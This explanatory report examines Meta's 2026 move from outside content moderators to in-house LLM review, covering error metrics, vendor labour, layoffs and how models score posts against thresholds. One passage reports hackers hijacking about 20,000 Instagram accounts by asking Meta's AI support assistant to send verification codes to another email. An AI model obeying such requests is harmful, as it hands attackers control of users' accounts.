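# Meta's March 2026 plan to move content review from outside vendors to in-house AI

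## How did Meta review content before the change, and who did the work?

Content moderation, also called content review, means deciding whether a post, advertisement or account breaks a platform's rules or the law, and what to do about it. Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook and Instagram, uses both software and people to do this. Most of the people have worked for vendors, outside companies that Meta pays to supply moderators. On 19 March 2026, Meta said it would use vendors less and rely more on AI systems built on large language models (LLMs), as Bloomberg Law reported in *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The older process had developed piecemeal over more than fifteen years.

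Facebook's first moderators were its own employees. Barrett (2020) interviewed one of them, Dave Willner, for *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, a New York University report. Willner joined a team of twelve in about 2009 and worked from a single page of rules. "We were supposed to delete things like Hitler and naked people," he recalled. He expanded the page into a 15,000-word document, which became the basis of the Community Standards, the public rulebook that Meta applies worldwide.

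### The path of a post

Software checks a post before any moderator does. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which the European Union's law on online platforms (the Digital Services Act, or DSA) requires, lists the main tools. Rate limits cap how fast an account can post, which stops many bots. Matching compares a post's text, images, video and links with material that Meta has already found to break its rules, and an exact or near-identical copy is usually removed at once.

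Matching works well on copies but badly when small differences matter. *How enforcement technology works* (Meta, 2022) gives the example of a misleading health headline. A screenshot of the headline that includes a computer's menu bar is still a violation, but a version with two words changed to make it true is not. Meta deletes the accurate version too if the matching is too loose, and leaves the screenshot up if it is too strict.

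The classmate's photo is new, so matching finds nothing, and the post goes on to the classifiers. A classifier is a machine-learning model that engineers train to score content for one type of violation, such as hate speech or graphic violence. It learns from thousands of past human decisions and, unlike an LLM, does not work from the text of the rule. A separate enforcement system then uses the score to decide whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, send it to a human reviewer, or do nothing.

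*How We Review Content*, by two Facebook directors (King and Gotimer, 2020), explains that the system may remove a post when a violation is "near-certain" and ranks less certain cases for human review. Meta sets the level of certainty required for removal. Before switching on a new tool, Meta runs it silently, logging what it would have done, and has reviewers check those decisions against current posts.

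The share of cases that software decided on its own varied greatly by type of rule. The counts below come from the same DSA report and cover Facebook posts in the EU, excluding advertisements, from January to June 2025. The percentages are calculated from Meta's totals.

| Rule | Posts removed | Removed automatically | Appeals | Appeals that led to restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 389,000 | 27% |
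| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 396,000 | 55% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 197,000 | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 312,000 | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 120,000 | 16% |
| All rules | 23.8 million | 81% | 2.25 million | 35% |

Excluding spam, the automatic share of removals drops from 81% to 66%. People still handled most bullying and threat cases. Fewer appeals succeeded in those categories than in nudity, where software handled nearly every case. This is weak evidence that people judge better, because users choose which decisions to appeal, and judging whether a picture shows nudity is different from judging whether a sentence is a threat.

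Back in Poland, a friend of the classmate reports the post, but a person may not review it. Meta explained in *How Meta prioritizes content for review* (2024) that its technology automatically acts, or declines to act, on reported content it can analyse. Software queues other cases by severity (how much harm the post could do), virality (how fast it is spreading) and the likelihood that it breaks a rule. King and Gotimer had warned in 2020 that reviewers would become less likely to see low-severity reports about posts that few people share, so a cruel joke with forty viewers could wait a long time.

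If the post does reach a person, that person should know Polish. Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) gives bullying as an example of a case that needs a reviewer with the right language and subject knowledge, because so much depends on how the people involved know each other. Each reviewer works through an individual queue and can pass hard cases up to specialists at Meta. Otherwise the reviewer decides and marks which rule the post broke. That mark also becomes training data for the classifiers, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. One former moderator in Austin, Texas, said he handled 500 to 700 posts a shift, according to The Irish Times' *The silent partner cleaning up Facebook for $500m a year*, a reprint of a 2021 New York Times investigation. Over eight hours, that is less than a minute per post.

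The teenager can then appeal by asking Meta to look again, and so can the friend if Meta leaves the post up. After that, some cases can go to the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions. In the EU in the first half of 2025, people who had reported Facebook posts contested 1.94 million decisions, and Meta took down about 190,000 posts as a result, roughly one for every ten decisions contested.

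### Measuring the mistakes

Content review can miss posts that break a rule or remove posts that don't. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 posts break a rule. The platform removes 90 posts, of which 80 broke the rule and 10 did not, and leaves up the other 20 that broke it.

The 10 innocent posts are false positives, or wrongful removals. The 20 violating posts still up are false negatives, or missed violations. Precision is the share of removals that were correct, here 80 out of 90, or 89%. Recall is the share of all violating posts that the platform found, here 80 out of 100, or 80%.

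Prevalence is the share of views, rather than of posts, that involve violating content. If the 10,000 posts drew a million views in total, and 700 of those views went to violating posts (before removal, or because nobody caught them), prevalence is 0.07%. A single missed post can raise prevalence considerably if it goes viral, but has no effect if nobody opens it.

Suppose the platform now raises its threshold and removes posts only when it is more certain they break the rules. It removes 50 posts, 49 of them correctly. Precision rises to 98% and wrongful removals fall from 10 to 1, but recall falls from 80% to 49%. A drop in wrongful removals therefore doesn't by itself show that review improved. Knowing the recall would help, but it is hard to measure because someone has to find the violations that everyone missed.

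Meta's real figures are less complete. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, admitted in late 2018 that moderators got more than a tenth of their decisions wrong. Barrett applied that rate to the three million items a day that users and software were then flagging on Facebook, and estimated 300,000 mistakes a day if moderators reviewed them all. Both numbers are old. Meta first gave a worldwide figure for precision in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025): more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. It also said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all posts. That percentage is small mainly because almost all posts are harmless and nobody proposes to remove them. People made hundreds of billions of posts that quarter, so a rate below 0.1% could still mean up to 100 million wrongful removals per 100 billion posts.

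Meta later reversed 4.1% of the automated decisions it made on Facebook and Instagram in the EU in the first half of 2025. For ordinary Facebook posts, the rate was higher in all 24 languages Meta reported, including 5.9% in Slovenian, 10.7% in English, 23.1% in Italian and 24.7% in Maltese. The 4.1% presumably covers a wider pool of decisions, including those on accounts. Meta calls the reversal rate only an approximate measure of error, because it restores some posts when the original decision was not a mistake, and many mistakes are never reversed. Even so, the fourfold difference between languages is hard to attribute to noise alone, and a single average can hide it.

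### The vendors and their staff

By 2010 the in-house team could not keep up with user reports. Willner told Barrett that there was little debate about moving the work to vendors, which he called "strictly a business-ops decision". In 2012, according to The Irish Times, Facebook sent employees to Manila and Warsaw to train staff of the consulting firm Accenture to decide whether to leave a post up, take it down or pass it on. Facebook had about 1,000 moderators by 2013, 4,500 by 2016 and 15,000 by 2020, most of them employed by vendors.

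The published total has barely moved since. In *The people behind Meta's review teams*, Meta (2022) wrote that its partner companies employed over 15,000 reviewers at more than 20 sites. In spring 2026, Meta's page on detecting violations still gave "over 15,000 reviewers", working in more than 80 languages. A round number that has hardly changed in six years is a poor guide to how many reviewers there were in any particular year. The 40,000 people whom Meta counts as working on safety and security are a much broader group.

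Meta's DSA reports give more exact figures, at least for Europe. Its counts for the EU's official languages in the first half of 2025 add up to about 7,900 reviewers for Facebook and Instagram. Two-thirds of them worked in Spanish or Portuguese, languages for which Meta's teams cover the whole world. German had 635 reviewers, Polish 135, Estonian and Latvian three each, Maltese one and Irish none. Another 4,600 reviewers worldwide handled material, such as nudity, that can be reviewed without knowing a particular language. The trade publication Social Media Today put the EU total at about 7,700 in March 2026 and about 5,900 in the next report, after the cuts had begun.

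Accenture, the largest vendor, employed more than a third of Facebook's 15,000 reviewers in 2021, under contracts worth at least $500 million a year. TaskUs, another outsourcing firm, earned about $150 million a year from Facebook, a third of its business. These are the best figures on contract value, but they are five years old and are a poor guide to wages, since Accenture's contracts also covered accounting and advertising work. Facebook had hired at least ten such firms since 2012. One of them, Cognizant, left content review after 2019, when press reports described low pay and poor conditions at its Arizona office.

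Covalen is the main vendor in Ireland and supplies Meta with both moderation and AI training. It employed some 4,500 people in 2026, about 2,000 in Dublin and 2,500 in Limerick, according to Eurofound's *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026). In Kenya, Sama was Meta's moderation partner for Africa for years. Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) describes its staff as "minimally-paid". Barrett also found vendors for the big platforms in the United States, the Philippines, India, Portugal, Spain, Germany and Latvia. Firm wage figures are much scarcer than headcounts, but he too called the labour relatively low-paid, without the salaries and benefits usual in Silicon Valley.

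Employees of Accenture, one of the vendors, said that moderators could lose their jobs if their quality scores showed mistakes more than 5% of the time. Zuckerberg, however, admitted to an error rate above 10%. The two percentages may have measured different things. Quality scores also depend on the judgment of the people who check the work, and Barrett found that arguments between moderators and quality-control reviewers took up a good deal of time.

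Meta's own employees wrote the policies, handled cases that vendors escalated, and reviewed some content as part of broader jobs. In March 2020, when the pandemic emptied the vendors' offices, Zuckerberg assigned the most sensitive material, on suicide, child exploitation and terrorism, to full-time staff. Software took over much of the rest, and he correctly predicted that it would wrongly remove posts. For example, a filter meant to catch pandemic profiteers flagged volunteers who were sewing masks for nurses.

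Meta says it uses vendors to cover different time zones, languages and markets. If someone reports a Tagalog post when it is the middle of the night in the Philippines, the system can route it to a Tagalog speaker who is awake somewhere else. The company also wanted reviewers with cultural knowledge, so that Mexicans rather than Spaniards would review posts from Mexico. This reasoning has some merit, but Barrett argued that Facebook had expanded into countries such as Myanmar and Ethiopia without enough moderators who knew the local languages, while people used the platform there to stoke ethnic violence.

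Money mattered at least as much, because vendors cost less than employees. Former Facebook staff told The New York Times that the arrangement also brought tax and regulatory benefits. Facebook could hire quickly through a vendor and later cut staff without laying off its own employees. Outsourcing also gave it grounds to deny responsibility for the moderators. When American moderators sued over their working conditions, Facebook argued that it was not liable because other companies employed them. After the judge ruled against it, Facebook settled for $52 million in May 2020. Sarah Roberts, who studies moderation at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Barrett that the system was a way to achieve "plausible deniability". Barrett wanted Facebook to bring the work in-house and double the number of moderators. Six years later, Meta is bringing it in-house using AI instead of more moderators,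 which is possible partly because vendor contracts are easy to end.

### The January 2025 change

A decision that Zuckerberg announced on 7 January 2025 affects nearly every figure Meta has published since. Facebook and Instagram would stop scanning for every kind of violation. Automated filters would concentrate on illegal and severe content, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud, and Meta would generally wait for a user's report before acting on lesser violations. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes him as saying that the filters would need "much higher confidence before taking down content". Meta also relaxed some of its rules at the same time, including those on hate speech, so some posts that had counted as violations no longer did.

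The announcement also ended Meta's use of outside fact-checkers in the United States. Fact-checkers work for news organisations and specialist sites and judge whether a claim is true. A claim they judged false usually got a label and a lower ranking. Moderators, by contrast, decide whether a post breaks a rule and should be removed.

Meta gave its reasons in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). In December 2024 it was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals were mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. It therefore switched off the automated systems that made the most mistakes, raised the thresholds for others, and in some cases required more than one layer of review before a removal. By the end of March 2025 it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. By the summer the reduction, measured weekly, had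 passed 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

Removals also fell steeply. On Facebook, Meta acted on 3.4 million items for hateful conduct in the first quarter, the lowest number since 2018, and spam removals dropped from 730 million to 366 million in a single quarter, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. The digital-rights group SMEX pointed out that a company that looks for fewer violations will make fewer wrongful removals, whether or not its platform is any safer. The same thing happens on the invented platform above when its threshold is raised.

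Meta responds that prevalence stayed largely stable, so users were not seeing much more harmful material. Its figures support this for most categories. The clearest exception is violent and graphic content on Facebook, which rose from 0.06–0.07% of views in late 2024 to about 0.09% in early 2025. It rose again in the second quarter, which Meta attributed to its own effort to reduce mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), it had reached 0.19–0.20% by the third quarter, then fell to 0.15–0.16% at the end of the year. It is unclear how much of the increase was real, because Meta estimates prevalence by having reviewers label samples of content. Meta attributed the third-quarter rise largely to better training for those reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples.

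Meta would later test its AI against "existing methods" that it had recently set to remove less content. By May 2025, those methods already included LLMs, which Meta used to take posts out of the human review queue when it was highly confident that they broke no rules.

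## What did Meta announce in March 2026, and how far has the change gone?

Meta first disclosed the plan on 11 December 2025, in a quarterly report on enforcement figures, covert influence operations and government requests for user data. In the last section, "Other Integrity Updates", Meta wrote that in one test the newest LLMs had beaten both its automated systems and its human reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonate celebrities. Meta said it would move to such models "over the next few years", "requiring less human review" wherever software could easily do the job, while people concentrated on the most sensitive and difficult cases.

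Six months earlier, Meta had instead said that LLMs were removing harmless posts from the review queue, which gave reviewers more time for posts that were more likely to break a rule. By December, Meta expected to need fewer human reviews overall, but it did not yet mention vendors.

### The statement of 19 March 2026

Meta gave more detail about the plan in three documents published on the same day. The main one, a newsroom post (Meta, 2026), opens with a different product, an AI support assistant that answers questions about accounts, resets passwords and takes reports of scams or problem posts. The post covers content enforcement only in its second half. A companion page, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (Meta, 2026), has more on testing, and a half-yearly integrity report adds a few lines on deployment.

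The time frame was again "over the next few years", with no end date. Meta said in the integrity report that it was beginning to deploy the new systems, so by March 2026 the work had moved beyond testing.

Meta said it would deploy the systems only "once we've seen them consistently perform better than our current methods". Under a stricter version on the companion page, a system must beat the existing ones "in all of our tests" before Meta moves to "AI-first enforcement". Meta did not define that phrase, but it presumably means that an AI system makes the first decision and people deal with some of what follows, such as appeals.

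The condition can be read in several ways. On the companion page, Meta also wrote that it compares each system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". Matching an expert who has time to think is harder than beating a vendor's moderator who spends less than a minute on each post, and beating the whole existing process, including its software, is a different test. It is also unclear how Meta weighs different kinds of mistakes, so a system that finds many more violations but removes slightly more innocent posts could count as better or worse. The condition is also relative to Meta's current performance. About one in ten of its removals was wrong in late 2025, so a system that got one in eleven wrong would be an improvement.

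Meta devoted half a sentence to vendors, saying it would "reduce our reliance on third-party vendors for content enforcement" as it deployed the AI systems. It did not promise to end the contracts. Meta said LLMs would take on repetitive reviews of graphic material and areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as drug sales and scams. People would still review content and make the highest-stakes decisions.

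In the other half of the sentence, Meta promised to focus on "strengthening our internal systems and workforce". On the companion page, it described this as a plan to strengthen its own "specialized team of people globally", meaning staff who know its rules well. Meta did not say whether this would involve hiring more people, training existing staff or giving them better tools.

Meta also said that its Community Standards "aren't changing as a part of this shift", and that users could still report posts and appeal decisions. That promise covered only this shift, and Meta kept changing the rules for other reasons. In that day's integrity report, Meta announced that it would redefine one category of violent groups. It would also remove content about QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, and Antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement, when the content came with signs of a threat. Differences in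 removals before and after March 2026 may therefore reflect new rules as well as new software.

Meta said the new systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with its earlier coverage of around 80 languages. That figure describes language coverage, not accuracy in each language, and the accuracy of Meta's older automation varied widely between languages.

In June, hackers took over about 20,000 Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support assistant to send verification codes to a different email address, according to Social Media Today (2026). Meta said it had fixed the fault. This was a problem with account security rather than content review, but in March Meta had also presented the assistant as a better way to report violations and contest mistakes.

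### What Meta left out

On the day of the announcement, Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* noted that Meta had not said how much of its contract workforce it might cut, at a time when thousands of contractors around the world were reviewing content for it. Meta also did not name the vendors it would use less. Bloomberg Law mentioned Accenture, but only as an example of a firm that supplied moderators. At least one supplier had already lost its work in February, when Meta ended a contract under which more than 1,000 Kenyans labelled data, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026).

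Meta also did not disclose the "specific accuracy benchmarks" it said every model must meet. Publishing them would help outsiders judge whether Meta was keeping to its own condition, and would tell scammers very little. Meta has fair reasons to keep other details of its defences private, such as which signals set off a check, because scammers would like to know them.

Meta said the rollout would happen "in phases" but did not list the phases, date them or say which types of content would come first. It promised to share "both successes and challenges" along the way. It does this mainly through its integrity reports. In December, Meta had announced that it would publish these twice a year instead of four times, to fit the DSA's reporting calendar, so outsiders would have fewer reports to go on during the transition.

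Meta also wrote in March that, starting with its next reports, it would use AI tools to help measure prevalence, which it had estimated from samples labelled by reviewers. This could make the estimates more consistent, but a rise or fall in reported prevalence after March 2026 may partly reflect the new method, as had already happened when Meta retrained those reviewers in 2025. If similar models both remove posts and label the samples, they may miss the same violations, which would then go uncounted.

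Within days, the Oversight Board's four co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, responded in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better coverage of neglected languages, and urged Meta to publish the results of its tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), so that people could see how the models perform in different cultures and in conflict zones. They also offered to assess the systems independently. Meta had said only that it would seek feedback from the Board, regulators and outside experts.

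### Half of review requests by June

Three months later, the change seemed to be happening much faster than "the next few years" had suggested. On 25 June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Meta had sped up its plan and that LLMs had already taken over about half of human review requests. Its sources were four people familiar with the matter, according to a summary on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). Meta wanted to reduce human involvement further by the end of the year, and human review of some types of content might fall by more than 90%. The plan covered advertisements as well as ordinary posts.

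Accounts of the article differ on when the first half of the requests was replaced. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts it in 2025, while the Chinese summary and a Ukrainian one give "this year", meaning 2026. The later date fits better with Meta's remark in March that it was only beginning to deploy the systems, though Meta's earlier use of LLMs may have replaced some of the requests in 2025.

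Review requests are items that would otherwise go to a person, and they make up only part of moderation. Suppose Meta's older software flags 1,000 posts, decides 800 itself and sends 200 to reviewers. If an LLM takes half of those 200, reviewers make 100 fewer decisions, and the automated share of all decisions rises from 80% to 90%. A headline writer could therefore use the same report to describe the change as half of the work or a tenth of it, depending on whether they count review requests or all decisions.

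Several outlets overstated the forecast. EMARKETER's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI* told advertisers that Meta would replace more than 90% of its "content review employees" for certain types of content. Social Media Today left out the restriction to certain types, attributed the figures to Meta itself, and concluded that AI would soon make virtually all decisions on posts and advertisements. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) was closer to the original, reporting that AI would handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for some types of content.

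The share of requests an LLM takes over can differ greatly from the share of employees it replaces, because some requests take longer than others. A team might get 1,000 requests a day, of which 900 take half a minute each and 100 take five minutes each. The easy ones take 450 minutes in total and the hard ones 500, so an LLM that took over every easy request would handle 90% of the requests but only 47% of the work. The share of jobs lost could also be larger than the share of requests taken over. A vendor that keeps only a tenth of its cases may decide that the site is no longer worth running, and then everyone there loses their job.

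Meta's DSA reports provide a rough check on the Financial Times figure. The EU reviewer total fell from about 7,700 in one report to about 5,900 in the next, a little under a quarter. That is steep but well short of half, although the counts may not cover the same months as the Financial Times figure, and contracts take time to run out.

The pace could be consistent with the March statement. Meta could automate most reviews of spam or nudity within a year and take several more years to do the same for threats and bullying, where people still made most removals on Facebook in the EU in 2025. Some employees thought the rollout was too fast and told the Financial Times that Meta lacked adequate ways to measure how well it was going. Meta rejected the criticism, heise reported.

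No newer figure for the year-end target had appeared by late November. The Guardian published a long report on Meta's moderation on 25 November, but neither bdnews24's summary, *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), nor Harrison Dupré's contains an updated share. Meta replied to the newspaper that it "began experimenting with more advanced AI systems" earlier in the year. That understates the change described by the Financial Times' sources, who said the systems had taken over half of the reviewers' requests by June. Meta's DSA reports will not show the share by themselves, because they count automated removals, which exclude requests that an LLM closes by leaving the post up.

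Coverage of the plan sometimes mentions an older plan with a similar name. In May 2025 Meta was preparing to automate what it calls privacy and integrity reviews, according to WYSU's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025). In those reviews, staff examine a new feature before launch and ask whether it could violate users' privacy, harm minors or help misleading content spread. The reviews don't determine whether individual posts stay up.

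### From Gemini to Muse Spark

Meta at first used Google's Gemini models for both moderation and user support, The Decoder reported, citing the Financial Times article. Meta then told staff to switch to Muse Spark, a model from its own AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The models were trained partly on human reviewers' past decisions, including those on appeals.

While Meta used Gemini, it was moving review from outside vendors to another outside supplier, Google, which could have raised its price or changed the model. With Muse Spark, the plan comes much closer to bringing the work in-house. Muse Spark also uses computing capacity that Meta is building anyway, which probably makes each review cheaper, though Meta has not published the cost of either model.

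The switch makes the test results harder to interpret. Meta did not name the model behind the results it published in March, and when it told the Financial Times in June that LLMs had made fewer mistakes than people in tests since March, it apparently didn't name the model then either. Two models given the same rule and the same post can produce different decisions, and one that is better at recognising scams may be worse at recognising satire. Under the terms Meta published in March, every model has to pass Meta's tests before deployment, so Muse Spark should have had to pass them for each type of content. None of the press accounts mentions whether it did.

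### Meta's own layoffs

Meta was also cutting its own staff in 2026, and the timing has encouraged people to treat the two programmes as one. On 13 March, six days before the moderation statement, Reuters reported that Meta might lay off up to 20% of its staff to offset the cost of AI infrastructure, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta could layoff 20% of its staff* (2026). Meta called the report speculative. On 20 May it cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. It also moved another 7,000 employees to other work, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026).

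Most moderators were not among those 8,000, because vendors employ them. Meta listed 75,472 employees at the end of June, including those who were leaving, but that count would not include a Covalen moderator in Dublin. Vendor staff lose their jobs when Meta lets a contract expire, and heise reported that the move to LLMs would affect them first.

In August, a Reuters investigation by Katie Paul described the plan behind the May cuts. Zuckerberg and his senior managers had drawn it up in January and called it Project OT, for Organization Transformation. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, would take over much of the daily work, and small groups of staff would oversee them. According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, the plan included scenarios that shrank some teams by as much as 60%, and a second round of cuts in November.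 Zuckerberg called off the November round the night before the May cuts.

Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* does not show that the 60% figure applies to content review. It reports that Meta confirmed the number but said it applied only to scenarios for certain teams and excluded several major ones. Meta declined to say which teams were covered, so review teams may have been in either group. Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, reported that some teams lost 30–40% of their people and struggled with the workload, but did not identify them as review teams.

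The investigation is indirectly relevant to moderation. Meta had expected agents to replace a lot of work quickly, but by July Zuckerberg was telling staff that the technology had not progressed as fast as he had hoped. Writing software and judging posts are different tasks, and an LLM may well be ready for one before the other. Still, Meta's leaders had planned large cuts based on an optimistic forecast while they were speeding up the change in content review.

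The Guardian's report in November provided direct evidence about the review teams. Harrison Dupré wrote that employees described "skeleton teams", and that one had tried to reach certain colleagues about a problem only to find that Meta had disbanded their teams. The size of the cuts is uncertain. According to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, layoffs reduced some groups by half or two-thirds, but Harrison Dupré wrote that some teams kept half or two-thirds of their staff. A team of 30 would have shrunk to between 10 and 15 people by the first account, and to between 15 and 20 by the second.

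Either version is hard to reconcile with the promise to strengthen the internal workforce. Meta might answer that it is replacing generalists with a smaller number of specialists, or that the employees who spoke to the Guardian came from the worst-hit teams, but it has not published headcounts that would show either. Zuckerberg told staff after the May layoffs that he did "not expect other company-wide layoffs this year". The Next Web noted that this wording leaves room for cuts to individual teams.

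### Savings or quality

The people who spoke to the Financial Times said the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year, as part of a wider effort to cut operating costs while Zuckerberg spends heavily on AI. Meta denied that saving money was the aim. According to *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*, a summary by the Ukrainian business site Економічна правда, the company said it wanted to make better use of a fast-improving technology and pointed to its test results.

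The savings estimate is hard to reconcile with the vendor contracts on record. At the rate Accenture charged in 2021, all 15,000 of Facebook's reviewers would have cost about $1.5 billion a year, so even dismissing all of them would not have saved "billions". Prices may have risen since, and the estimate may also include user support, the labelling of training data and some of Meta's own employees. The estimate comes from anonymous sources and none of the summaries breaks it down, so it is safer to treat it as a sign of how people inside Meta think about the plan than as a forecast.

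Meta plans to invest at least $130 billion in AI chips and infrastructure in 2026. Saving $2 billion on moderation would cover only 1.5% of that, and saving $5 billion about 4%. But Politis reported that analysts expect the investment to use up Meta's operating cash for the year. That would give the company reason to seek even relatively small savings.

The timeline partly supports Meta's explanation. Meta was testing LLMs on its rules and reporting good results by May 2025, more than half a year before its managers drew up Project OT. Wrongful removals were also a real problem that it needed to solve. But the speed of the later rollout and the smaller review teams look more like cost-cutting. If quality were the only aim, Meta would have good reason to keep experienced reviewers while it checked the new systems.

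Social Media Today suggests that Meta is also making the change because it hopes to sell its models to other businesses and needs a working example of AI that replaces staff. The article has no inside evidence for this, but the move from Gemini to Muse Spark is consistent with it.

An LLM that is more accurate than a moderator is usually cheaper too, so cost and quality mostly favor the same choice. They conflict only when an LLM is cheaper but less accurate. Under the condition Meta set in March, people would keep reviewing content in those cases. Meta has not named any type of content that stayed with moderators after an LLM failed the company's tests.

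## How does a language model review a post?

A large language model can read a rule and a post together and judge whether the post breaks the rule. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that a classifier, by contrast, "never actually sees the safety policy".

Meta has published little about how its system works. In May 2025 it wrote that it had begun by training LLMs on its Community Standards, but it has not disclosed what instructions it now gives the models, how much of a user's history it includes, or what level of confidence it requires before removing a post. OpenAI, TikTok's owner ByteDance and several research groups have described comparable systems in detail. Meta has to solve the same problems, though it may have built some parts differently.

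### From the rule to a verdict

Suppose a teenager posts a photo of a classmate with a mocking caption. The system gives the LLM the post and Meta's bullying rule, and asks whether the post breaks the rule. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download, works this way. It takes a written policy and a piece of text, and returns a decision with its reasoning. OpenAI has published sample policies for it in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

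A smaller model, CoPE, outputs a single digit, 1 or 0. One of its creators is Dave Willner, who wrote Facebook's early rulebook. In *CoPE* (2025), Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues give every policy the same four parts: a definition of the harm, a list of what violates the rule, a list of exceptions, and some borderline examples.

Meta's rules are now much longer. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counted 26,298 words, about four-fifths of them detailed enforcement instructions, compared with 3,014 words for the smaller social network Bluesky. The researchers tested several models on 4,000 Bluesky posts, varying how much of Bluesky's policy each model was given. With only a short description of each type of violation, the models flagged far too many posts. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share they flagged and improved their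 F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by up to 25%. One model's speed fell only from 61 posts a minute to 49 with the longer instructions.

A platform can also show the model past decisions. When Majumdar and colleagues replaced the detailed rules with ten past decisions for each type of violation, the best model did almost exactly as well. But the examples included images, which slowed the model above from 49 posts a minute to about 10.

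*UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance system that uses fewer precedents. It searches about 100,000 violations labelled by moderators and gives the model the three most similar to the new video. In a simulated test, the system caught 54% of otherwise missed violations with these precedents, up from 51% without them, but precision fell from 85% to 78%. The precedents are all violations, which may push the model towards removal.

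The classmate's photo matters as much as the caption. CoPE and gpt-oss-safeguard accept only text, but many newer models also accept images. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), a study of content that advertisers want to avoid, found that models given both images and text beat text-only versions in almost every comparison. For video, UNIVID first generates a caption of up to 150 words, which moderators can check against the footage. ByteDance trained its own captioning model partly because commercial ones sometimes refused to describe harmful material.

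Unlike a classifier that returns only a score, an LLM can also state which rule a post broke. Its explanation can be wrong even when its verdict is right. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given. A moderator handling an appeal could start from the explanation but would still have to check it against the rule.

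### Combining weak signals

A reviewer can spot some violations only by putting several details together. In one example Meta gave in March 2026, its AI stopped an account takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. A person who saw only one of these signs would probably have thought it harmless.

A hypothetical example shows why the combination matters. Suppose hackers take over one account in 10,000 on a given day, and each of the three signs is 20 times as common on a hijacked account as on a normal one. One sign raises the chance of a takeover from 0.01% to 0.2%, which is far too low to justify locking the account. All three raise it to 44% if the signs are independent. The true figure would be lower because the signs probably aren't independent. For example, people who travel may also have to reset a password.

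Older software can add up signals like these if engineers choose them in advance. Meta's other example better shows what an LLM might add. Meta's AI detected a fake sporting-goods shop that combined a real company's logo with unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. A model that reads the image, the prices and the link together can detect the mismatch even if no engineer listed that combination.

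Context would help with the classmate's photo too, because the caption might be a joke between friends. The model can consider that only if the system supplies earlier comments or information about how the two know each other. Majumdar and colleagues tested each post without the surrounding conversation and listed this as a limitation, especially for rude replies.

### Scores and thresholds

A yes-or-no answer doesn't tell the platform how sure the model is. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Filter-And-Refine*, explain how TikTok gets a score from an LLM. They train the model to answer with one word, "Yes" or "No", and look at the raw score it gives each word before answering. If those scores are *a* for "Yes" and *b* for "No", the probability of a violation is

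e^a / (e^a + e^b).

With raw scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the result is 0.82. Ideally, 82 of every 100 posts with that score would break the rule. But according to research that Chakrabarti and colleagues cite, LLMs used for moderation are often overconfident, particularly on unfamiliar posts or ones designed to fool them. A platform therefore has to correct the scores by comparing them with careful human decisions.

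The platform then sets two score thresholds. It removes posts above the upper one, leaves up those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a human reviewer. In the invented example below, an LLM has scored 10,000 posts, of which 1,283 break the rule.

| Score | Posts | Posts that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 400 | 388 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 300 | 255 |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 300 | 180 |
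| 0.20 to 0.50 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Below 0.20 | 8,000 | 160 |

The next table shows the results of four pairs of thresholds, assuming for now that reviewers never make mistakes.

| Remove at or above | Leave up below | Sent to a person | Wrongful removals | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 1,600 | 12 | 160 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 1,300 | 57 | 160 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 600 | 12 | 460 |
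| 0.80 | 0.50 | 300 | 57 | 460 |

Human review falls by 81% from the first row to the last with the same model, while wrongful removals rise almost fivefold and missed violations almost threefold.

Real reviewers make mistakes, and if they get one decision in ten wrong, the first row has about 99 wrongful removals and 234 missed violations, while the last has about 69 and 478. Using fewer reviewers then reduces wrongful removals, because reviewers were making many of them, but it still roughly doubles missed violations.

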